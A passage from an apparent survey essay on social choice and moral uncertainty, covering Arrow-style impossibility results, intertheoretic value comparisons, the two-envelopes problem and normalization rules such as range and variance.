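- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: society's ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how individuals rank *x* and *y*. In particular, it doesn't change when a third option is added or removed.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one whose strict preferences always become society's.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all four if there are three or more options. His rules ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen let the rule use each person's utility function, so that it could take strength of preference into account. He also required that society's ranking stay the same when each function is given its own positive affine transformation, since the transformed functions describe the same people. Arrow's conclusion still follows under this requirement.

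The key step takes a few lines. Consider two collections of utility functions, *u*₁ to *u*ₙ and *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, in which each person prefers the same one of *x* and *y*, or is indifferent in both. For each person who isn't indifferent, let

*a*ᵢ = (*v*ᵢ(*x*) − *v*ᵢ(*y*)) / (*u*ᵢ(*x*) − *u*ᵢ(*y*)) and *b*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ(*x*) − *a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*x*).

The two differences have the same sign, so *a*ᵢ is positive. For anyone indifferent between *x* and *y*, let *a*ᵢ = 1 and *b*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ(*x*) − *u*ᵢ(*x*). Either way, *a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ equals *v*ᵢ at both *x* and *y*. By Sen's requirement, the transformation can't change society's ranking. The transformed functions can differ from the *v*'s only at other options, and by independence those options don't affect how society ranks *x* and *y*. Society therefore ranks *x* and *y* the same way under both collections.

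For example, suppose that *x* and *y* have utilities of 5 and 4 for Ann, and 0 and 100 for Bob. Multiplying Ann's function by 100 and subtracting 400 changes her utilities to 100 and 0. Dividing Bob's by 100 and adding 4 changes his to 4 and 5. On paper, Ann now has much more at stake than Bob, where before he had much more than she did. A rule that meets both requirements has to rank *x* and *y* the same way before and after this rescaling, so it can use only the fact that Ann prefers *x* and Bob prefers *y*. It is therefore a rule of the kind Arrow studied, and with three or more options it is dictatorial.

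Pearce's *Individual and Social Welfare* (2021) gives an example, which Peitler and Schlag retell, of how much information is lost. One option gives each of four children 1,001 toys and lets a fifth child die a terrifying death from an illness. The other gives the four children 1,000 toys each and cures the fifth. The four prefer the first option, and the fifth prefers the second. Together, the two requirements force society to decide this case exactly as it would if the four children would die under the second option and the fifth would only lose a toy under the first.

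A utility function contains the information that a toy matters less than a life only as a ratio of two differences, one between having 1,000 and 1,001 toys and the other between living and dying. Calculating that ratio requires a third outcome, in which the same child dies, but independence excludes that outcome from the comparison.

Letting the ranking of two options depend on the utilities of a third doesn't help. d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, considered rules whose ranking of any three options depends only on the utilities of those three. Suppose there are at least four options, *x*, *y*, *c* and *d*, and take two collections of utility functions that agree about *x* and *y*. We can construct a third collection that agrees with the first about *x*, *y* and *c*, and with the second about *x*, *y* and *d*. The rule must rank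 *x* and *y* the same way in the third collection as in each of the other two, so the utilities of *c* and *d* make no difference to that ranking. The same argument reduces larger sets to pairs, as long as the set leaves out at least one option.

The economist Paul Samuelson had conjectured in 1967 that Arrow's result would survive if individuals and society all had von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved a version of this. Their assumptions differ from Sen's, and Brandl and Brandt separate the two sets:

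- Sen asked only for a complete and transitive social ranking of three or more options, and applied independence to every pair of them.
- Schmeidler and Kalai needed four or more options and a social ranking that itself satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. In return, they applied independence only to sets consisting of some sure outcomes and all the lotteries over them.

Sen's theorem also allows any utility functions, while functions over lotteries must be expected utilities. Philippe Mongin showed in 1994 that the result also holds for expected utilities. Schmeidler and Kalai added a continuity axiom and reported that the conjecture fails without it. According to Brandl and Brandt, Aanund Hylland pointed out in 1980 that the continuity assumption is unnecessary. If both claims are correct, Hylland's other assumptions must differ from Schmeidler and Kalai's.

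### Which premise to give up

Arrow's theorem does not require that individuals count equally, so it still applies if an agent builds fixed probabilities for its hypotheses into the rule. The agent can satisfy Arrow's other conditions by accepting a dictator, for example by always acting on the most probable hypothesis. A dictator is less objectionable among hypotheses than among people, but an agent with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would ignore hypotheses with a combined probability of 0.6.

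If the same agent instead compares options by majority vote, weighting each hypothesis by its probability, its preferences may not be transitive. Suppose the hypothesis with probability 0.4 ranks *x* above *y* above *z*, and the other two rank the options *y*, *z*, *x* and *z*, *x*, *y*. Then *x* beats *y* by 0.7 to 0.3, *y* beats *z* by 0.7 to 0.3, and *z* beats *x* by 0.6 to 0.4. Brandl and Brandt accept such cycles and let the agent choose a lottery. They rank one lottery above another if, when an outcome is drawn from each, a randomly drawn voter is more likely to prefer the first lottery's outcome. Here a lottery with a 40% chance of *x*, 20% of *y* and 40% of *z* at least ties with every alternative. However, the method assumes that each voter's order of the sure outcomes determines how that voter ranks lotteries, so it discards strength of preference. Brandl and Brandt also show that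 for von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences, a rule that treats everyone alike and meets their other conditions exists only if each person sorts the options into two classes, good and bad, in which case the rule is to count approvals.

Sen proposed giving up completeness. He asked whether Nero's gain when Rome burned could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. If a million Romans each lost as much on a scale from 0 to 1 as Nero gained, his gain would outweigh their losses only if his unit had more than a million times the average weight of theirs. Sen's model, as Pivato describes it, allows a range of possible weights and ranks one option above another only if the first comes out higher under every set of weights in the range. The resulting partial ranking still settles more cases than unanimity does. In the previous section's example, an agent uses the same reasoning when it chooses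 B knowing only that *k* lies between 4 and 14.

Other proposals give up independence of irrelevant alternatives. Pearce blames logical positivism, which restricted science to what observation can verify, for leading Arrow to impose this condition. Peitler and Schlag separate two demands in Arrow's framework: preferences about options outside the menu must not matter, and removing an option from the menu must not change the ranking of the rest. They show that weakening either demand, with some further axioms, leads to range normalization, which sets each person's utility to 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best before adding.

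John Nash's bargaining solution of 1950 also relies on a third outcome, which is what everyone gets if negotiations fail. It maximizes the product of people's gains over that outcome. Doubling one person's utility function doubles every product, so the choice of units doesn't affect the ranking. But the solution also violates Harsanyi's premise that society obeys the expected-utility axioms. Suppose one option gives Ann and Bob gains of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. Both products are 0, so Nash's rule ranks the options equally. A coin toss between them gives each person an expected gain of 0.5, and the product of those gains is 0.25, so the rule ranks the toss above both options.

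The remaining premise is that every function may be rescaled separately. d'Aspremont and Gevers instead assumed that all the functions share a unit while each keeps its own zero point. They showed that adding the utilities is then the only rule that satisfies independence, the Pareto principle and equal treatment of individuals. Roberts notes that dropping equal treatment also allows weighted sums.

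A common zero without a common unit does not help if that zero is itself a convention. We may then multiply each function by its own positive number and add the same constant to all of them. For example, we can halve Bob's function, add 1 to both his and Ann's, double Bob's, and subtract 1 from both. These permitted steps leave Ann's function unchanged but raise Bob's by 1, so their zeros no longer coincide. We are therefore as free as before to change each function's zero and unit separately. An agent that wants to keep Arrow's conditions and still add its value hypotheses needs a common unit, either from something the hypotheses share or from further preferences that compare outcomes across them.

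## Fixing the unit by what the hypotheses have in common, 1989 to 2020

Moral philosophers applied the weighted sum to a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, with the theories as the value hypotheses. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes a lottery winner who wants to give the money away. The winner has a credence of 0.4 in a theory that ranks recipients by how much good the money does. It assigns a value of 1,000 to giving to a malaria charity and 10 to giving to the winner's family. The winner has a credence of 0.6 in a second theory, which adds special duties to relatives and assigns 40 to the charity and 60 to the family. The weighted sums are 424 for the charity and 40 for the family, so the winner gives to the charity even though the second theory, which favors the family, has the higher credence.

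Many philosophers like this result because it lets a large stake outweigh a somewhat higher probability, as when a driver who expects no crash still wears a seatbelt. But if we multiply the second theory's values by any number above 33, the family wins.

Makins gives two reasons why the theories may fail to settle the multiplier. The first is the reference problem, that some pairs of theories disagree about what moral value is, and neither theory describes its own kind of value in the other's terms. The second is the scale problem, that each function can be rescaled even when the theories agree about the nature of value. For example, a health official may be certain of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and still not know how steeply the extra weight should rise.

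### Pleasure against self-realization

Catholic theologians were arguing about how to act under moral doubt in the sixteenth century, but modern philosophers took up the question late. Two of the first, James Hudson in 1989 and Edward Gracely in 1996, concluded that comparing amounts of value across moral theories makes no sense. Hudson's example was pleasure and self-realization, much like Carr's example of happiness and virtue.

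*Moral Uncertainty* sets out a more general argument, which Ittay Nissan-Rozen made in 2015, that it is meaningless to say a difference in value is larger under one theory than under another. On this argument, claims about the size of a difference get their meaning from a theory's ranking of gambles, and no theory ranks gambles that mix its own prizes with a rival's. The argument assumes that a theory's values consist of nothing more than its ranking of gambles, and most proposals for a common unit reject that assumption.

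MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord answer Hudson by imagining Rebecca, who gives equal credence to Hudson's two theories. She can choose a life of vast pleasure and almost no self-realization, or one of perfect self-realization and almost no pleasure. She can also choose a middle path, with one cocktail fewer than the first life and one morning of contemplation fewer than the second. The middle path seems clearly right, and they infer that we have intuitions about how even these two goods compare.

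The inference supports less than it may seem to. Suppose the middle path has 99% of the best available value on each theory, and each extreme life has 0% on the theory it neglects. The middle path then wins whenever one theory's range from worst to best counts for between 1/99 and 99 times as much as the other's. Sharing the intuition therefore rules out only exchange rates outside that band. If the middle path had only 60% of the best value on each theory, the band would run from 2/3 to 1.5, but few people have intuitions that precise.

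### Acting on the most probable theory

Gracely advised working out which theory is most likely to be right and following it. In 2014, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a refined version called "my favourite theory". The rule needs no unit because it never adds values from different theories.

Gustafsson and Torpman's refinements deal with ties. Suppose John is split evenly between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. A rule that let him follow either would allow him to sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Gustafsson and Torpman therefore say he should not follow whichever of the tied theories he violated most recently. If his favourite theory permits several options, he should use the next most credible theory to choose among them.

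A harder question is what counts as one theory. If a person has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rival, the person is to follow utilitarianism. If the person then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different forms, and has a credence of 0.3 in each, the person is to follow the rival, although utilitarianism is no less plausible than before. Gustafsson and Torpman reply that two theories count as the same if the person is certain never to face a situation in which the theories differ on what the person should do.

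*Moral Uncertainty* objects that almost any two theories differ in some rare case. A person may have a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in each of 98 forms of prioritarianism that differ only in how much extra weight they give to the worse off. Utilitarianism is then the favourite, so the person follows it even in a case where all 98 forms imply that its verdict is wrong. Gustafsson later suggested, following an idea of Christian Tarsney's, that the person should group all mutually comparable theories, pick the most probable group, and maximize the weighted sum within it. That handles the example if the 98 forms are comparable with one another. But the original rule was attractive because it needed no unit, and the person now has to know which theories share a unit, and what that unit is, before applying the revised one.

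One could instead choose the option most likely to be permissible. This rule gives the same answer however we divide up the theories, and in the example it follows the 98 forms of prioritarianism. But both rules pick only options that at least one theory ranks first, so neither would let Rebecca take the middle path.

### Matching theories on a case they share

In 2006 Jacob Ross proposed looking for a pair of options whose difference in value is the same under both theories. That difference then serves as the common unit. If the pair is A and B, we multiply the second theory's function by

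*a* = (*u*₁(A) − *u*₁(B)) / (*u*₂(A) − *u*₂(B)),

so that the step from B to A has the same size in both.

The method works best when two theories differ on one point. *Moral Uncertainty* compares a utilitarianism that counts only humans with one that counts all sentient creatures and gives each animal half the value of a human. A world with 100 humans is worth 100 under both. Adding 800 animals leaves its value at 100 under the first theory but raises it to 500 under the second. If someone had written the second theory's values as 20 and 100, matching the two theories on the 100 humans would multiply both values by five, restoring 100 and 500.

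Ross did not explain how to tell that two theories agree about the size of a difference. Andrew Sepielli offered a test in 2009. Take three options A, B and C. If

(*u*₁(A) − *u*₁(B)) / (*u*₁(B) − *u*₁(C)) = (*u*₂(A) − *u*₂(B)) / (*u*₂(B) − *u*₂(C)),

then the theories count as agreeing about these options, and we set *u*₁(A) − *u*₁(B) equal to *u*₂(A) − *u*₂(B). The test uses only ratios of differences within each theory, which are meaningful on any interval scale.

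MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord show that the test gives contradictory results. Suppose Annie and Betty have each lived 16 years, and saving either gives her nine more. A utilitarian counts the years. A prioritarian adds up the square roots of the lengths of people's lives, so that extra years count for less in a longer life. We can save both, only Annie, or neither. Under each theory, saving Betty as well as Annie adds as much value as saving Annie alone, so both ratios are 1 and the theories pass the test. The value of saving Annie is 9 for the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. If Annie and Betty have instead each lived 64 years, the theories pass the test again, but the prioritarian value of saving Annie is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian units.

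The two rates can lead to different decisions. Suppose a decision-maker gives the theories equal credence and can give either nine more years of life to a 16-year-old or twelve more to a 64-year-old. The utilitarian prefers helping the older person by 3 units, and the prioritarian prefers helping the younger person by about 0.28. At the first exchange rate, the prioritarian's preference is worth about 2.5 utilitarian units, so the decision-maker helps the older person. At the second, it is worth about 4.7, so the decision-maker helps the younger one. Sepielli withdrew the proposal because of this objection.

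The test does no better with two theories that agree on nothing. If one values only hours of pleasure and the other only paintings, three options with 0, 1 and 2 hours of pleasure and the same numbers of paintings pass the test, which makes an hour equal to one painting. Three options with 0, 1 and 2 hours and 0, 10 and 20 paintings also pass, which makes an hour equal to ten paintings. We can get any exchange rate by choosing suitable options.

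A third theory can sometimes connect two that have nothing in common. *Moral Uncertainty* describes Abel, who is unsure whether pleasure, accomplishment or both are valuable, but is certain how they would trade off if both were. If he thinks each good is worth as much in the theory that values it alone as in the mixed theory, which values both, then the mixed theory sets the exchange rate between the other two. Beth is also unsure which of the goods are valuable, but she is certain that they would be incomparable if both were, so her mixed theory sets no rate. Abel and Beth have the same utility function for the pleasure-only theory and the same one for the accomplishment-only theory, so the rate depends on their further beliefs.

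In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) argues that such beliefs belong to the theories. On this view, a theory's content includes both its values and the claims that explain them, and all of this content determines how to compare the theory with others. If beauty is a reason for action in two theories, then, other things being equal, it is an equally strong reason in both.

These matches can contradict one another, however. Suppose a person has some credence in each of three theories. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge; on the second, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty; and on the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. If each good has the same value under every theory, a unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney answers that a person with these credences must explain why one of the goods matters more under one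 theory than under another, and is irrational without such an explanation. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think this begs the question, since the sceptic denies that anyone has to hold beliefs about how a good's value compares across theories.

A standard act might avoid the need to match theories pair by pair. Sepielli briefly suggested defining the unit as the difference in value between two acts, such as listening to music and killing for fun, just as a metal cylinder once defined the kilogram. But an egoist and a utilitarian disagree about how large that difference is. Even drinking a cup of tea, which affects only the drinker, fails as a standard, because its value depends on the size of the population under average utilitarianism but not under total utilitarianism.

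### When the match gives one theory nearly all the weight

A match can seem natural and still have drastic consequences. Consider total utilitarianism and a version that counts only people who already exist. They agree about existing people, so we scale them to give those people's welfare the same value. Suppose a policy takes one unit of welfare from each of 7 billion living people and gives one unit to each of 10 trillion future people. (*Moral Uncertainty* estimates roughly 10 trillion future people if humanity has a one-in-ten chance of lasting as long as a typical mammal species.) The weighted sum favours the policy whenever the credence in total utilitarianism exceeds 0.07%.

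In 2016, Brian Hedden used average and total utilitarianism to turn this kind of result into an objection. Suppose that a policy would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness, and that a unit of average happiness counts as much as a unit of total happiness. The average would fall by half its original level, and the total would rise by 6 billion times that level. The gain is 12 billion times the loss, so the policy has the higher expected value unless the agent is more than 99.9999999916% confident in average utilitarianism. Hedden concluded that no choice of unit would solve the problem, because for any fixed fall in the average, the average theory would decide the matter when the increase in population is small, and the total theory would decide it when the increase is large.

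MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that nobody would accept this form of argument about facts. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, that hypothesis would have dominated any decision about the test, but that was no reason to think the destruction of the planet would be less bad. They argue that a moral theory under which more is at stake should likewise carry more weight.

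The reply works against someone who accepts that the stakes are comparable but dislikes the result. It doesn't help with average and total utilitarianism unless there is a fact about how their stakes compare. There was such a fact in Teller's case, because a single scale of value covered both a successful test and a burning atmosphere. Comparing the stakes of the two moral theories requires a scale that covers both.

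### One scale that every theory describes

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord posit such a scale, by analogy with mass. Philosophers disagree about what makes it true that one stone has twice the mass of another. Comparativists hold that relations between objects, such as one being more massive than another, are basic. Absolutists hold that each object has an amount of mass in itself, and that the relations follow from these amounts. Only absolutists can make sense of a world just like ours except that everything has twice the mass, since the mass relations would be the same in both worlds.

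*Moral Uncertainty* takes the absolutist side about moral value. It holds that each option has some amount of choiceworthiness, and that moral theories are rival claims about that amount. Two theories can therefore rank all gambles the same way even if one makes every difference in choiceworthiness twice as large as the other does. On this view, moral theories are more like physicists who disagree about how hot the sun is than like Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers, which show different numbers because their scales differ.

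The main evidence is the case of Sophie, who used to think that her friends' welfare mattered more than strangers' and now thinks that everyone's matters equally. She may have concluded that friendship adds no value, so her friends matter less than she thought, or that she has a kind of kinship with everybody, so strangers matter more than she thought. The two conclusions lead to utilitarian functions that rank all gambles identically. Yet Sophie may fittingly feel disappointed in the first case and newly connected to strangers in the second.

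The difference affects what she should do if she is still unsure. Suppose her old view counted a stranger's welfare for 1 and a friend's for 2. Everybody then counts for 1 under the first new view, where friendship adds nothing, and for 2 under the second, where everyone is kin. She has a credence of 0.2 in the new view, whichever it is, and 0.8 in a theory of rights. She can help someone by one unit if she breaks a rule that is worth 0.3 under the theory of rights. Breaking the rule loses 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. It gains 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 under the first new view and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 under the second, so she should break it only in the second case.

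On the common scale, conflicting matches do not contradict each other. In the example of Annie and Betty, the rates of 9 and 16.5 belong to two versions of prioritarianism, and a person can give some credence to each. Theories that agree on nothing can also be compared, since each has a version for every possible unit. But the question of which exchange rate is right becomes the question of how much credence each version deserves. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend answering it like any other question in ethics, with intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments. They would give very little credence, for example, to a version of prioritarianism on which a year of healthy life for someone in a rich country matters a million times as much as it does under utilitarianism.

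Sophie has good evidence because both versions of her new view keep part of the old one. Somebody who is undecided between a theory of pleasure and a theory of accomplishment, and has never held a view that combined them, has no such evidence. The scale ensures that one exchange rate is correct, but that person may have no way to find it. The scale exists only if absolutism about value is true. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord concede that a theory that includes the comparativist view may remain incomparable with the others.

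Sepielli had earlier suggested using blame as the scale, so that two differences in value are equal if choosing the worse option deserves equal blame in each case. This requires degrees of blame to have a unit of their own, and it is hard to see where that unit would come from. Ross had also suggested deriving the rates from what an agent ought to choose under uncertainty. *Moral Uncertainty* objects that this reverses the explanation, because we decide what to choose partly by asking how the stakes compare.

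### Carr's "whatever value is correct"

Jennifer Carr proposed in 2020 to leave theories out of the calculation. An agent can be unsure how valuable an option really is without asking which theory is true, just as a traveller can be unsure how far away a town is. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* restates the proposal as a formula. The expected value of an option *a* is the sum, over all numbers *λ*, of

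*P*(the correct value of *a* is *λ*) × *λ*.

Every term refers to the same function, described as the correct moral function, whatever it is, so there seem to be no units to convert.

Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty Without Unjustified Value Comparison*, agrees that the comparison is harmless once the agent has probabilities of this kind, but asks how the agent could justifiably get them. Suppose a man wonders whether he may eat fish. He reads a blog in which the utilitarian Peter Singer recommends maximizing the function *F*₁, and finds a lost manuscript in which W. D. Ross, a philosopher of moral duty, recommends *F*₂. He considers only which function gives the right answer, not the theories behind them. But to treat −6 from *F*₁ and 1 from *F*₂ as rival values of one quantity, he must assume that Singer and Ross used the same unit, which he has no reason to think.

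Aboodi also describes a case in which the procedure works. A diner named Inti feels that animal suffering is negligible next to human concerns, but suspects this feeling is a prejudice. Assuming the feeling is sound, she gives eating the fish a value of 1, going without it −1, and morally neutral acts 0. Keeping this unit in mind, she then supposes the feeling is a prejudice. Going without the fish is as frustrating as before, so it stays at −1, but eating it now gets −6. With equal credences, eating has an expected value of −2.5 and going without has −1, so she sends the fish away.

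Inti gets her unit by matching her two hypotheses on a shared case, the frustration of a missed meal, which she holds constant. The match affects her choice, since she would eat the fish if the second hypothesis's values were less than 0.4 times as large. She can justify it because she built both hypotheses from her own intuitions with that unit in mind. Aboodi notes that the justification would be just as good if she called them theories. Carr's proposal therefore moves the comparison from the sum to the step where the agent assigns probabilities. Somebody like Inti can make the comparison at that step, but the reader of Singer and Ross can't.

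### One dollar as the yardstick

A good that has value under all the hypotheses may be easier to find than a verdict common to them all. Money has some value under most hypotheses about what a person should want, so an agent could divide each utility function by the value of one more dollar under that hypothesis, which makes the dollar worth 1 in each rescaled function. The agent can estimate these values by asking what it would pay to save a forest if one hypothesis were right, and what it would pay if another were.

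Suppose a donor gives equal probability to H1 and H2 and can fund a library or a park. Under H1, a dollar is worth 1 and the library is better by 200. Under H2, a dollar is worth 0.001 and the park is better by 5. If the donor adds the functions as written, the library has the higher total. In dollars, the library's advantage under H1 is $200 and the park's advantage under H2 is $5,000, so the park has the higher total. Converting to dollars divides H2's function by 0.001, which multiplies all its differences by 1,000.

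The rescaling is right if a dollar matters as much under H2 as under H1, and its relative value is low under H2 only because parks and everything else that money competes with matter enormously. If instead money hardly matters under H2 and everything else has its ordinary importance, the rescaling inflates H2's influence a thousandfold. H2's utility function and the donor's answers about what it would pay are the same in both cases. The answers give exchange rates between parks and dollars within each hypothesis, but not between H1's dollar and H2's dollar.

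The inflation has no upper limit. If a dollar were worth a billionth of a unit under H2, the factor would be a billion. If money had no value under H2, the donor would have to divide by zero. If an extra dollar were a loss because money corrupts people, dividing by its negative value would reverse all of H2's preferences.

The yardstick's value can also vary within a single hypothesis. If utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, a dollar is worth about 100 times as much to someone with $1,000 as to someone with $100,000. Suppose H1 values every dollar equally and H2 values money logarithmically. Matching them on a poor person's dollar gives H2 a unit about 100 times smaller than matching them on a rich person's dollar. Annie and Betty's ages caused the same difficulty for Sepielli's test.

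### The two-envelopes problem

An agent that can't settle on an exchange rate may try to average over the possible ones. Suppose H1 and H2 are equally probable, and H2's unit is equally likely to be twice H1's or half of it. One option gains one unit under H1, and another gains one unit under H2. If the agent fixes H1's unit at 1, H2's unit is 2 or 1/2, which averages to 1.25, so it picks H2's option. If it fixes H2's unit at 1 instead, H1's unit is 1/2 or 2, which also averages to 1.25, so it picks H1's option.

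Let *k* again be H2's unit divided by H1's, and write *E* for the average over the agent's uncertainty about *k*. The exchange rate is *E*(*k*) if H1's unit is held fixed and 1/*E*(1/*k*) if H2's is. The second rate is smaller whenever *k* is uncertain, and equal otherwise. Here the two rates are 1.25 and 0.8. In the earlier example, where *k* was equally likely to be 1 or 19, they were 10 and 1.9.

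The name comes from a puzzle about two envelopes, one of which contains twice as much money as the other. After you pick one, the other seems equally likely to contain twice as much or half as much, which averages 1.25 times what you hold. This suggests that you should swap, and then, by the same reasoning, swap back. The mistake is easy to see if the envelopes contain $10 and $20. Each contains $15 on average, so swapping gains nothing. Dollars are a unit that stays the same in both possibilities.

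The agent with two hypotheses has no such measure. Switching from H1's unit to H2's halves all the numbers in the case where *k* is 2 and doubles them in the case where *k* is 1/2. The probabilities stay at one half each, but the second case now has four times as much influence relative to the first as before. Each possible value of *k* is in effect a further hypothesis with its own free unit.

Averaging the logarithm of *k* avoids the asymmetry. Since 2 and 1/2 are equally far from 1 in logarithms, this gives a rate of 1 whichever unit is fixed. But an agent with a genuine common measure should average the amounts, as with the envelopes. The logarithmic rule also fails if *k* has any chance of being zero, for example because the animals have no moral importance.

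Brian Tomasik, who writes about animal suffering, gave a version of the problem involving animals in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, on the website Reducing Suffering. You can help two elephants or one human. You are evenly split between counting all animals equally and weighting them by brain size, which in this example gives an elephant a quarter of a human's weight. If you measure in units of the human's welfare, helping the elephants is worth 2 on the first view and 1/2 on the second, or 1.25 on average, against 1 for the human. If you measure in units of the two elephants' welfare, helping the human is worth 1/2 on the first view and 2 on the second, or 1.25 on average, against 1 for the elephants. Tomasik notes that you might keep changing your mind about whom to help.

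One reply, *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, recommends holding human welfare fixed. It argues that we know human experience directly, so our uncertainty is about how other animals' experiences compare with it. The post acknowledges that the choice of common unit can change results radically, and that fixing human welfare tends to favour other animals. The inequality between the two exchange rates explains why. Suppose a human life is equally likely to be worth one chicken's life or a million. On average, a chicken's life is then worth about half a human life if human lives are the unit, but a human life is worth about 500,000 chickens' lives if chickens' lives are the unit.

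The reply is convincing where the uncertainty is factual. If suffering of a given intensity is equally bad in any creature, and we are unsure only how intensely a hen suffers, human pain has the same value in every case we consider. But doubts about which features of a creature make its welfare matter can apply to human welfare too.

*Moral Uncertainty* illustrates the difference with an example. Thomas thinks human welfare matters ten times as much as animal welfare because humans are rational as well as sentient. Suppose he comes to think there is a 50% chance that the two matter equally, and he can help either one human by one unit or animals by four units. If he doubts that rationality adds any value, animal welfare keeps its value of 1 and human welfare is worth 10 or 1, which averages to 5.5. He should help the human, since 5.5 is more than 4. If he suspects instead that animals are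 rational in the sense that matters, human welfare keeps its value of 10 and animal welfare is worth 1 or 10, which also averages to 5.5. He should then help the animals, since 4 × 5.5 = 22 is more than 10.

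## Reading a unit off the utility function's own shape, 1959 to 2020

An agent that finds nothing to match across its hypotheses can still set a unit for each utility function separately. Over any list of options, a function has a best value, a worst value, an average and a spread, and dividing the function by one of these quantities gives it a definite unit. Multiplying the function by ten beforehand doesn't change the result, because it also multiplies the quantity by ten.

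For a utility function *u*, the main proposals set one of these to 1:

- Range: max *u* − min *u*, the best value minus the worst.
- Best minus average: max *u* − mean *u*.
- Average minus worst: mean *u* − min *u*.
- Mean difference: the average of |*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)| over all pairs of options *x* and *y*.

The agent in the earlier example assigns a probability of 0.9 to H1 and 0.1 to H2. H1 values options A, B and C at 1, 0.8 and 0, while H2 values them at 0, 0.5 and 1, multiplied by a unit *k*. H1's function is left unscaled, and each rule sets *k* to its measure of H1's function divided by the same measure of H2's before scaling. Both ranges are 1, so the range rule gives *k* = 1 and the agent chooses A. The best value exceeds the average by 0.4 under H1 and by 0.5 under H2, so the best-minus-average rule gives *k* = 0.8, and the agent again chooses A.

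Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord favour another measure of spread, the variance, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. The variance is the average squared distance of the options' utilities from their mean, and setting it to 1 means dividing the function by its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. A function that values all options equally has no influence on a choice, so they measure a function's influence by its distance from the nearest function of this kind. To do this, they treat each function as a point in a space with one dimension per option and take the straight-line distance. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so functions with equal variance have equal influence. But calculating the variance requires a probability for each option. If the agent used its current probabilities, the exchange rate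 would shift whenever it learned more about which options it would face. They therefore use the probabilities the agent had before any evidence, which few agents could state.

### Relative utilitarianism

The mathematician John Isbell proposed setting the range of everyone's utilities to 1 in a 1959 paper on game theory. Sen objected in 1970 that other scales look just as fair. For instance, one could give each person's worst option 0 and make the utilities of all the options add up to 1, which amounts to the average-minus-worst rule if everyone has the same number of options. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that the range rule is nonetheless the only way to compare people's utilities if utility measures only preference. That claim needs an argument because Sen's alternative exists.

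Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proved in *Relative Utilitarianism* that, for preferences over lotteries, only one rule satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. The rule rescales each person's utility function to a range of 1 and adds the results. Their main change was to independence of irrelevant alternatives, which no longer prevents society's preferences from depending on the strength of individual preferences.

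A weaker requirement remains, which Dhillon (1995) also uses in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*. An option is redundant if everyone considers it exactly as good as the same lottery over the other options. If people change their minds about which lottery matches a redundant option, but it stays redundant, society's ranking of the other options must not change.

The clearest account of how such axioms determine the unit comes from Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*. They start from Harsanyi's weighted sum, with each function's range set to 1 and weights that may still depend on everyone's preferences. They then add three axioms:

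- Separability: the exchange rate between Ann and Bob depends only on Ann's and Bob's preferences. It follows that each person's weight depends only on that person's own preferences, so society can't give Ann extra weight for being in a minority.
- Invariance: the exchange rates don't change when people change their minds about redundant options.
- Anonymity: society treats everyone alike.

Suppose Ann's utility for some option rises from 0.3 to 0.7. By invariance, her weight stays the same if the option is redundant before and after the change. By separability, her weight doesn't depend on other people's preferences, so it also stays the same when their preferences make the option not redundant. Repeating this step for other options shows, roughly, that Ann's weight doesn't depend on her own preferences either. Anonymity then makes everyone's constant weights equal. The proof requires at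 least three people and more than six times as many options as people.

The variance rule also satisfies separability and anonymity, since it scales each function by itself and treats everyone alike. It violates invariance, because changing the value of a redundant option changes the variance. Anyone who wants the range rule in particular therefore has to defend invariance. The comparison between people, on the other hand, comes mainly from anonymity. Dhillon asks which axiom turns incomparable utilities into comparable ones, and answers that all of them do so together, but that if she had to name one, it would be anonymity, which rules out a different scale for each person. (Her own theorem later appeared in print with errors in both its statement and its proof. Börgers and Choo do not know whether anyone can repair them.)

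For an agent with value hypotheses, the counterpart of anonymity is the premise that equally probable hypotheses get equal weight once their ranges are equal. The theorem doesn't derive it.

### Lockhart's equal stakes

The philosopher Ted Lockhart applied the range rule to moral uncertainty in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), calling it the "Principle of Equity among Moral Theories". In any situation, the agent should give the best available option the same degree of rightness under every theory, and do likewise for the worst available option. If a theory ranks all the options as equal, the agent should count them all as maximally right under that theory.

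Lockhart sets the scale afresh for each decision, so a theory's preference can't count for more in one decision than in another. A utilitarian's preference about pricking someone with a pin counts for as much as one about letting a million people die. In a choice between two options, the preferred one always gets 1 and the other 0, so the rule amounts to a majority vote weighted by probability, which can produce cycles of preference across choices. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord show that every rule that rescales the functions separately for each decision has this defect, because with two options the rescaled functions show only which option each theory prefers.

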